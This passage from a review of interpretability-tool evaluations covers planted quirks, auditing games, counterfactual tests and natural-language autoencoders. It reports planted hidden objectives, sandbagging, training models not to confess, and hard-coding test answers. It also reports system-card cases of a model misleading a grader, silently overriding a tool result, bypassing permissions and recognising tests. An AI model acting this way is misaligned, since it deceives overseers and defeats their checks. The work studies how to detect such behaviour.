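Minder and colleagues think the vectors come from overfitting. All the fine-tuning texts share a topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. A small calculation shows how this would work. Suppose the ideal change to an activation is a vector c on the fine-tuning texts and zero on ordinary text. If the model can only add the same vector b everywhere, and a share p of its training texts are fine-tuning texts, it minimises

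p‖b − c‖² + (1 − p)‖b‖²

and the best choice is b = pc. With p = 1, the model adds all of c to every text, because nothing in training penalises it for doing so.

To test the explanation, they replaced the part of each activation along the difference vector with the corresponding part from the model before fine-tuning. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models. It lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them, as expected if the vector is a product of overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but it also rose when they replaced the part along unrelated vectors.

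They also mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 fine-tuning documents. One ordinary text for every ten documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably. The calculation above predicts a reduction of only 9%, since p would be 10/11, so the models probably learn to add the vector selectively once they see some text on which it does harm. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above the level for identifying the broad aim. But mixing also weakened the false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so the low grades don't clearly show a failure of the tool.

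When Minder and colleagues applied the lens to ordinary chat tuning, it revealed little or nothing. For five false-fact organisms in each of two models, they also subtracted the base model's activations instead of the chat model's. The difference then included everything that chat tuning had changed, but the agent still did about as well. Narrow fine-tuning evidently leaves a much stronger trace in the activations than chat tuning does, so success on these organisms doesn't show that the lens can reveal what instruction tuning changes.

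### Seven ways to plant the same behaviour

If the traces depend on the training data, planting the same behaviour another way might hide it from the tools. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Model Organism Lottery* with three harmless quirks. One model organism treats false claims about cakes as true, another favours Italian food, and the third mentions submarines whenever the subject is military.

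They planted each quirk in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with seven techniques:

| Technique | Training data | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | OLMo's own preference data, with some pairs that show the quirk | 1 |
| Post-hoc DPO | Preference pairs that show the quirk, after normal training has ended | 2 |
| Transcripts | Example conversations that show the quirk | 2 |
| Synthetic documents | Articles, advertisements and similar texts that imply it | 2 |

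When a technique has two variants, one uses only quirk data and the other adds an equal amount of unrelated data. Integrated DPO is meant to imitate a quirk that arises during ordinary post-training. Quirk pairs make up less than 2.5% of its data, according to the researchers' online summary of *The Model Organism Lottery*.

A quirk may be easier to detect simply because an organism shows it more often. Szablewski and colleagues therefore adjusted the learning rate and amount of training until the organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often. On test prompts, nearly all variants showed the quirk at a rate within 6 percentage points of the integrated variant's. On unrelated prompts, the quirks appeared in 0.14% of answers on average. A language model given ordinary answers from the organisms could rarely guess the quirk. It did fairly well on OLMo's two submarine organisms trained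 on synthetic documents, so the main results leave out all submarine organisms trained on such documents.

The version that Szablewski and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 54 organisms and four tools: steering with activation differences, the logit lens, SAEs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A later version covers 61 organisms. It drops SAEs from the main results because they gave little valid signal, and adds the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for changes in representation between layers.

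The later version also includes 96 "students". Each is a clean model that learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a teacher, usually one of the organisms, built on the other model family. These are the average success rates of the activation oracles:

| Organisms | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All seven techniques | 41.1% |
| Integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Students of all trained teachers | 16.3% |
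| Students of transcript teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of synthetic-document teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of post-hoc DPO teachers | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated DPO teachers | 4.8% |

The oracles' success varied several-fold between organisms that showed their quirks about equally often. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data are written in an unnatural style, which makes the quirk easy to find. A student model trains only on its teacher's normal answers, so it doesn't learn that style.

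The techniques had no reliable ranking. Integrated DPO was one of the two hardest in nearly every case for the oracles and for steering, but not for the logit lens on Italian food. The order of the others changed with the quirk and sometimes with the base model. Even new training data for the same submarine quirk mostly made it harder to find. Repeating the cake experiment with the training data in a different order changed little, which suggests that the differences are not random. However, the tools scored low on most of the cake organisms, which left little room for variation.

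Mixing in unrelated data gave inconsistent results, even though Szablewski and colleagues used much more of it than Minder and colleagues had needed. In eight comparisons with oracles on OLMo, mixing made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and neither in four. The studies may disagree because Minder and colleagues kept the number of fine-tuning documents fixed and let the behaviour weaken, while Szablewski and colleagues trained until its strength matched. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in Qwen and Gemma the traces had shrunk with much less loss of belief.

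Two models with equal quirk rates can still behave differently. Both could recommend Italian food in half their answers, one in passing and the other at length. Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge that some of the variation may come from such differences. Their model organisms are also small, and integrated DPO changes only one stage of post-training.

The oracles and the logit lens worked better when they could compare an organism with the model it came from. For an ordinary chat model, the obvious comparison is with its base model, but the difference between the two includes everything post-training changed. So far, the only evidence that a tool can pick out one behaviour from a difference between two models comes from narrow fine-tuning.

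### Auditing games

An auditing game tests whether investigators can find a planted behaviour without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier games with human teams. In one, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden reward-seeking objective. In the other, teams could not tell from the models' answers alone which models were deliberately underperforming. Such games are hard to repeat because the players know the answer afterwards.

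AuditBench replaces the human teams with an agent and plants behaviours in more than one way. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring Russia's interests, in separate copies of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using either transcripts or synthetic documents. They then trained each copy not to confess, using either SFT on evasive answers or KTO, a preference method that also trains the model away from confessions. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

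The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The best tools, at 52–58%, used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model under investigation to answer or continue, without looking inside it. Tools that read or changed activations helped or hurt depending on how the model was trained. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on synthetic-document models trained with SFT not to confess, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models trained with KTO.

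The most successful tool, at 58.0%, gives the instruction-tuned model plain text to continue, without a chat template, as one would with a base model. It found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on synthetic documents. The format may have suited these models unusually well because they had learned the behaviour from plain documents. The tool helped much less on models trained on transcripts.

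Even a tool that finds relevant evidence may not help the agent. For one model that cheats on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about code and missed the cheating. Steering towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. When a tool fails in an auditing game, it is worth checking whether its output was uninformative or the agent misused it.

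### What a failure shows

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that planted tests are useful even though they are artificial. A planted rule is simpler than the behaviour of a real chat model, so a tool that can't find the rule is unlikely to explain that behaviour. On this view, failing a planted test is evidence that a tool won't work on real models, although passing one shows little about whether it will.

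Their own test produced many failures. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B's instruction-tuned version to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. The hidden rule uses one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation at all. An agent saw ten decisions, plus the output of one tool, and had to predict further decisions. These are its average accuracies:

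| Extra information | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching is a refined gradient method, and only the two gradient methods helped consistently. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. In a benchmark that didn't control for this, a tool could get credit for information that anyone could have got from the model's answers.

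Zhong and colleagues also examined the tools' scores directly, and the results show that the agent isn't the main reason for the failures. Whether a fact belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance-patching scores. For the logit lens, it added 2%, while which fact it was explained 47%. The logit lens mostly showed what the prompt was about, which was information the agent already had. SAE scores separated facts in the rule from the others no better than chance.

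Failure on a planted test suggests a tool will fail on real cases only if the planted test is easier in every relevant way, which is doubtful for the SAEs. These were Gemma Scope SAEs trained on the base model, so the poor results might come from reusing them on a model that had changed twice since then. SAEs trained on the fine-tuned models would be needed to tell whether the problem was this reuse or the SAE method itself.

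Fine-tuning can also damage a model organism. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two of the cake organisms, both of which show their quirk about 71% of the time. One repeats itself when asked ordinary questions, and the logit lens finds fewer cake-related words in it than in the other. Across 19 organisms from the Lottery study, the logit lens did better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). This is only suggestive, because the training technique could affect both general knowledge and how well the logit lens works.

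Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence from 80 of the Pando models, which they retrained with DPO on the same rules. The original models had lost 14% of their score on a test of conversation, and retraining restored much of it. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities improved most, so damage to the models may have caused part of its original failure. Such damage would make tools look worse than they are, whereas the traces that Minder and colleagues found make them look better.

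Wang and colleagues also propose a cheap repair, which is to average the weights of the organism with those of the model it came from:

W = (1 − q) W_original + q W_organism

When q = 1, merging leaves the organism unchanged, and smaller values restore more of its general ability but weaken the planted behaviour. The researchers applied merging to new organisms that had demographic biases in medical reasoning, such as tending to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. Merging preserved the models' abilities better, and an auditing agent's success again correlated with how well an organism had kept its abilities. But this standard treats an organism as realistic if it stays close to the model it came from. A chat model that picked up the same bias during normal post-training might represent it differently.

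## Tests on behaviour nobody planted

When a chat model makes an ordinary mistake, researchers have no planted answer to compare with a tool's output, but they can change the prompt and see whether the mistake goes away. A good explanation should let someone predict the result. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this property counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader would expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it doesn't, the explanation was a poor guide to the model's answers. The paper found that explanations from GPT-4 and other models often misled in this way, and that more plausible explanations were no more reliable.

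In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test interpretability tools. They built CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated pipeline that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and tests what causes it.

### From an odd answer to a tested claim

CHIVE has four steps:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
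2. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour in a single answer.
3. The investigator edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour occurs now. It tries 5 to 15 edits per behaviour, including some that test rival explanations.
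4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the pipeline keeps only investigations with high scores.

In one case, a user asked the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. It contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min. For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma claimed that it lies between 2 and 9, and it made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. These are the investigator's main edits:

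| Edit to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain the two parameters | 73% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Request to look for bugs | 43% |
| Parameters renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
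| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |

Gemma's errors come from the names max and min appearing together, not from the rest of the script. But the investigator's written report isn't entirely reliable. It lists reluctance to point out bugs as a refuted explanation, although asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these reports to be partly wrong, so they evaluate tools only against measured outcomes.

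They turn the outcomes into claims that a particular edit changes the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard everything in between. Renaming the parameters to "a" and "b" gives a true claim, the explanatory comment would give a false one, and the request to look for bugs would give no claim. The gap between the thresholds makes it less likely that a claim is mislabelled by chance. The difference between two rates from 30 answers each has a standard error of up to √(2 × 0.25/30) ≈ 13 points, so a change of 50 points is nearly four standard errors.

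### Three tools and no improvement

A predictor agent then reads the original transcript and one claim, and gives the probability that the claim is true. In the main experiments the agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8. One version of the agent has only the transcript. The others can also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations:

- An activation oracle answers the agent's questions about a stretch of the transcript, using the activations there.
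- A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in English. The agent picks up to 32 tokens per call and gets a description for each.
- An SAE returns the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 tokens, with a short description of each feature.

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games. They excluded steering and activation patching because changing the model's activations comes close to running the experiment that the agent has to predict.

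These are the AUCs on 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B, with three different models as the agent:

| Agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool beat the transcript alone. Most of the differences are tiny, but the NLA cost Gemini almost half of its performance above chance.

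The tools didn't help on 1,497 claims about Qwen3-8B either. On Gemma, Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of calls from 2 to 10 and the number of tokens per call from 16 to 64. The AUC differed from that of the transcript alone by −0.012 to +0.004, and none of these differences was distinguishable from zero. They also had Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings for each tool overnight, but this produced no gain. The result was the same when they removed their quality filters and when they let Qwen3-8B reason before answering.

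There was at least a little room to improve on the transcript-only agent, though nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects of an edit may be unpredictable without running it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, it beat Opus 4.8 by 0.015 on the unfiltered claims but tied on the filtered ones. Llama 3.1 8B learned to predict Qwen's behaviour equally well from the same data, so there is no sign that Qwen relied on access to its own internals.

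### Why the descriptions did not help

Each claim links a feature of the prompt to a behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both, but both were usually visible in the transcript anyway. The outputs almost never included the causal link between them, which the agent needed. Only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%) came with an NLA description that explicitly stated the link. Searching the descriptions of every token, not just those the agent had picked, raised the share to 1.2%.

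Weaker hints were more common. A judge model found at least one supporting hint for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Used alone, these hints predicted whether a claim was true with an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for the transcript on the same claims. Adding them to the transcript-based prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information the agent already had.

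Sometimes a description did help. Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The NLA's descriptions of the explanation repeatedly mentioned this idea and contained nothing about decompilers. The agent correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake when given only the fragment.

In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent concluded that Gemma had produced the name itself and that changing the default wouldn't matter. Without the NLA, the agent had traced the name to the default setting.

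The tools also made the agent more inclined to predict that an edit would have no effect. With the NLA, the agent's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. This is partly a shifted cutoff, like those that affect copied probes. Recalibrating the agent's probabilities could correct the shift but wouldn't improve the AUC.

### Tuning, planting or a different question

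CHIVE provides little evidence on whether tools built on base models work on chat models. The NLAs, at least, were native tools, since their developers had trained them on the two models in the test. Karvonen and colleagues tested no base models, so they can't tell whether the tools would have done better before instruction tuning. The earlier successes don't suggest that tuning caused the weaker results either, because many of those auditing games also used instruction-tuned models.

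The change from planted to natural behaviour is a more likely reason. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves content in the activations that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, researchers have trained "taboo" models to keep a word secret. An auditor can often find the word by looking for a concept that is active at the start of the model's turn but absent from the text. When Gemma misreads randomNum, the cause is in the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks out of place.

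If that explanation is right, whether these tools help depends on where the cause of a behaviour is, not on whether someone planted it. The results on the Pando models from the previous section support this. Zhong and colleagues planted their rules, but the rules depended on facts in the prompt, and SAE features and the logit lens didn't help there either. Two gradient methods helped a little. CHIVE didn't include any gradient methods, so its result applies to tools that describe activations, not to interpretability in general.

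The agent's task is also different. In an auditing game it has to find out what the unusual behaviour is, whereas in CHIVE it already knows the behaviour and has to judge whether a particular edit would change it. A tool could be good for the first task and useless for the second. Testing agents on CHIVE's task with planted behaviours would separate the two explanations.

The text used to train the tools might still cause a smaller problem. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their NLAs on text resembling pretraining data, while CHIVE applies them to conversations. SAEs get noticeably worse when they are moved from pretraining-like text to conversations. Training an NLA on conversations and repeating the test would show whether this matters.

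### How an NLA learns to describe activations

The best evidence that such tools help on production models comes from NLAs, so it is important to know what their training rewards. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖²

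Nobody labels the texts as right or wrong. To keep them readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries of the text that the activation came from, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting from that style. Their NLAs for three Claude models left 20–40% of the variance unexplained.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text identifies an activation, not that it describes what the activation does. In an invented example, a model has only two activations, one for requests it will refuse and one for requests it will answer. If the verbalizer writes "winter" for the first and "summer" for the second, the reconstructor can learn to restore both perfectly, even though neither word explains what its activation does.

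Many details in real descriptions are false, although the descriptions aren't arbitrary like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more often true. They could check only claims about the text, so nobody knows whether claims about the model's reasoning follow the same pattern. In their tests, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that unsupported details increased in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour.

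That increase in usefulness is consistent with CHIVE, because a description can become more informative during training without telling readers anything they couldn't get from the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness.

### Faulty training data in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic uses NLAs to audit its models before release and reports some of the findings in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's capabilities and risks. In the most convincing case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, including one prompt they answered in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue in that prompt. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with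 "champagne".

The tool led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that the behaviour came from training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data without the tool and found such examples. This strongly supports their explanation, but proving it would require retraining the model without those examples.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the NLA was necessary. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause, and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses. Opus 4.1's first three hypotheses included the faulty data every time, and Opus 4.5's did six times out of ten. In three other cases from the NLA work, each model's first three hypotheses included the reported cause at least eight times out of ten.

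So the cause could be guessed without the NLA, although the people who wrote the descriptions of the behaviour knew the answer, which could have made guessing easier. The NLA may still have helped in choosing which guess to pursue, since an NLA description that mentions Russian before any clue favours some hypotheses over others. But CHIVE tests that kind of choice, and the tools gave no advantage on it.

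In another of these cases, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491, but it reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on its own result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output, supported this account and provide the evidence for the causal link. The NLA was mainly useful for suggesting where to look.

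### Claims about graders and tests

System cards often use such tools to find out what a model believed. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The NLA's descriptions presented this as a way to mislead a grader, which the model's output never mentioned. But the variable's name already suggests this to anyone who reads the script, so it's unclear how much the NLA added.

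Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a simpler version of this behaviour in Opus 4.6. A user asks for an odd number, but the system prompt contains code that rewards even ones, and the model almost always gives an even number. They edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the original and edited descriptions into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector, so the description has some connection to the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector might work like an added instruction, in which case the result wouldn't show that the original activation contained a belief about rewards.

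The evidence on whether a model recognises that it is being tested is more systematic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each answer by Opus 4.6 and marked the transcript as "aware" if the NLA's description of any of them referred to a test. They marked 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding work and more than 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness and fell when they steered against it. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

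These percentages depend heavily on the rule that one token is enough to mark a transcript. If the grader wrongly marked 1 description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly mark 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and recommend only relative comparisons. These comparisons are more convincing because a constant error rate wouldn't explain why the measure responds to steering and rewriting.

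Šekrst and Geld raise a different objection, that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond to the same changes as one representing a belief about being tested. Some descriptions that counted as aware do little more than identify a format, for example by noting that a task resembles SWE-bench, a programming benchmark. A model may recognise a benchmark's format and still behave exactly as it would elsewhere.

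### What the model believed and what it would have done

In an online summary of their work, Karvonen and colleagues give three reasons why their negative result may not fully apply to system cards. Most behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations. CHIVE also relies on finding the answer by rerunning the model, while auditors turn to interpretability when they can't do that. Finally, system cards tend to describe what a model believed, whereas CHIVE tests whether someone can predict the effect of an edit.

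Karvonen and colleagues add that claims about beliefs often imply such a prediction. One system card states that "the model viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy". This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass was illegitimate. Many of these readings are also taken after the action, when a representation of deception may only reflect what has already happened. They recommend treating causal claims based on such tools as suggestive evidence only. Three of the four worked on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

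Samuel Marks, one of the four, commented on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, that CHIVE is a fair test and lowered his confidence in the tools. But he expects them to be most useful where changing the prompt is impractical. For example, a model might refrain from serious harm only because it recognises a test, and it is very hard to build a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone. This is a reasonable case for the tools, but their output is also hardest to check in such situations.

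CHIVE may also underestimate the tools, because the agent was much more capable than the models it studied. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) show why this could matter by asking Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. Qwen usually did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text, so the descriptions brought out information that it had but couldn't report. Opus 4.8 did much better still from the text alone.

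A company auditing its newest model may not have a much stronger model to read the transcripts. An NLA could then add information that no available reader would find. Bazzani and Mossing got less encouraging results when they tested whether NLA descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused Qwen's wrong answer. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their improvements to the method raised it. One explanation they consider is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

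## What to test before claiming that a tool works

The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested gave an agent plenty of relevant information, and only a comparison with giving the agent the transcript alone showed that it didn't need that information. Other results depend just as much on a comparison that is easy to leave out. A base model's probe can look excellent until someone compares it with a new probe fitted on the chat model, and a steering vector can look effective until someone compares it with a random vector of the same length. Which comparisons are necessary depends on the claim, so nobody needs to run them all.

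### Three claims that need different evidence

Someone might claim that a probe fitted on a base model still works on its chat version without refitting. They might instead recommend a method, such as linear probes for monitoring chat models. Or they might use a tool to make a claim about a deployed model, such as that it refused a request because it represented the request as harmful.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the evidence they require, using Judea Pearl's three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. An association between a layer's activations and refusals shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. An intervention, such as replacing the activation, can show that changing the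 layer changes refusal on the tested prompts, but not that the layer is the only mechanism or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks. A counterfactual claim is about a single event, such as whether a different activation would have led to a refusal on a particular prompt where a jailbreak succeeded.

A monitor needs only an association that holds on the text it will monitor. Joshi and colleagues discuss a similar, "pragmatic" position, which judges tools by their success on well-chosen proxy tasks. They object that a tool can succeed on the proxy for reasons that don't apply to the real goal. This problem is serious when the proxy is a set of short statements and the goal is to monitor conversations, but much less so when the proxy is a random sample of the chat model's real conversations. Even that sample won't include jailbreaks that appear after it was collected.

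Claims about a deployed model's mechanism need a further check, because the answer can depend on the analyst's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares more than 7,500 defensible variants of a circuit analysis of one model on one task. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the variants, attributes the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers. The second, from 28%, attributes it to a sparse circuit in the late layers. Two randomly chosen variants disagree with probability

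1 − Σp²

where p is the share of each conclusion, and this comes to 73%. Some of those disagreements concern only the circuit's size. But the totals for layers alone are 47.9% early, 43.6% late and 8.5% middle, so two variants still disagree about the layers 57% of the time. Anyone who asserts such a fact should repeat the analysis with other reasonable settings and report how often the conclusion changes.

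### The model, the template and the training recipe

For all three claims, the most basic test is to run the tool on the instruction-tuned model, inside its chat template and at the token where it will be used. This would catch a probe that detects harmfulness at one token but refusal a few tokens later. Armstrong and colleagues ran this test for refusal but not for their other tools. None of the general standards described below explicitly includes it.

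A method also needs testing on several model families before anyone recommends it. In one sentence of their conclusion, Da Silva and colleagues urge researchers to evaluate steering on a wide array of models and tasks. They say in the introduction that the discussion section will give recommendations, but it mostly offers hypotheses about why models differ.

The hypotheses are still useful for choosing models. Many developers now end pretraining with a second stage on better data. Da Silva and colleagues tested their suspicion that this stage made DoLa fail, and found no difference between OLMo checkpoints from the end of each stage. But in Gemma 2 9B, which was trained by distillation, the logit lens gave the top token a probability of nearly 1 already in early layers, unlike in the other models. A good test set should therefore include models with different training recipes as well as different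 developers.

Da Silva and colleagues don't say how many model families are enough to test. If a method fails in 30% of families, a researcher who tests three at random has a 34% chance (0.7³) of seeing no failure. With eight families, the chance falls to 6%.

### What to compare the score with

A reused tool should be compared with the native tool, as in Armstrong and colleagues' recovery ratio. The native tool also has to work. Removing Gemma 2 27B's own refusal direction stopped the refusals but made every response repetitive, so Armstrong and colleagues excluded that model from their removal test.

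Control directions show what effect an arbitrary vector would have. Armstrong and colleagues use several random controls, including one that is exactly orthogonal to the native direction. That one differs little from a plain random direction, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are already nearly orthogonal, with a typical cosine of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016. Both kinds of control take little effort to run, and they can overturn a result. In a 2026 study by Syed that Armstrong and colleagues cite, a misalignment direction mapped between model families changed the target model's behaviour, but random and orthogonal directions changed it about as much.

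A stricter control repeats the whole fitting procedure with labels that have nothing to do with the concept. Tsatsos fitted 38 directions this way. For 35 of them, he split his eight groups of prompts into two halves in every possible way, and for the other three he used labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, these directions rotated about as much as the safety direction, which rotated 30–35°. Without this control, the safety direction's rotation could have been mistaken for an effect specific to safety.

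The best-known version of this idea is the control task, which *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced for probes of grammar. A control task gives each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can learn the labels only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task has a selectivity of only 5 points. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

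Control tasks also have flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control task. The best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, so it is a poor match for the real task. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on the real task. It therefore looked like the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. Low selectivity is a reason to investigate a probe further, but isn't enough to reject it.

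Researchers still adapt random-label controls to current models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's reasoning will succeed. Earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A truthfulness probe could similarly exploit repeated subjects. If Paris appears in both the training and test statements, researchers can give all statements about Paris the same random label to measure how much the probe gains by recognising the city.

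The remaining test is to compare the tool with a method that has no access to the model's activations. Tsatsos recommends running a text classifier beside every probe, on the same test and on at least one dataset that the probe was not trained on. The obvious comparison for steering is a prompt, and for explanations it is a person who reads only the transcript. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most case studies in system cards don't include a comparison with reading the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the interpretability tools added. They suggest separating what is visible in the transcript from what could be learned only with the tool.

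### Causal tests and side effects

Probes can find directions that barely change the model's output when used for steering, and SAEs with good reconstruction can still lead researchers to the wrong features. To support a claim that the model uses a feature, researchers therefore need to intervene on it. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a simple test: if a tool labels a feature "references to Paris", increasing the feature should produce more references to Paris. The intervention success rate measures how often this happens.

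A large enough edit to a model's activations can make its text incoherent, so Bhalla and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge how coherent the answers remained. They compared methods using edits of similar size on 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" The interventions often reduced coherence and did worse overall than simple prompting. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that are easy to steer, so they regard the results as a kind of upper bound.

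Coherent text can still hide damage to other abilities. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure this for circuits. Let K be the share of a task's performance that disappears when they disrupt the circuit. Their score is

net = min(1, K) − average of max(0, K_j)

where K_j is the loss on each of the model's other tasks. Suppose that disrupting a refusal circuit removes 90% of refusals. It also costs 10% of performance on arithmetic and 50% on translation, and improves grammar by 20%. The score is 0.9 − (0.1 + 0.5 + 0)/3 = 0.7. The improvement counts as zero so that it can't cancel out the damage elsewhere. The same formula would work for steering, where AntiPaSTO changed answers to control questions as readily as answers about honesty.

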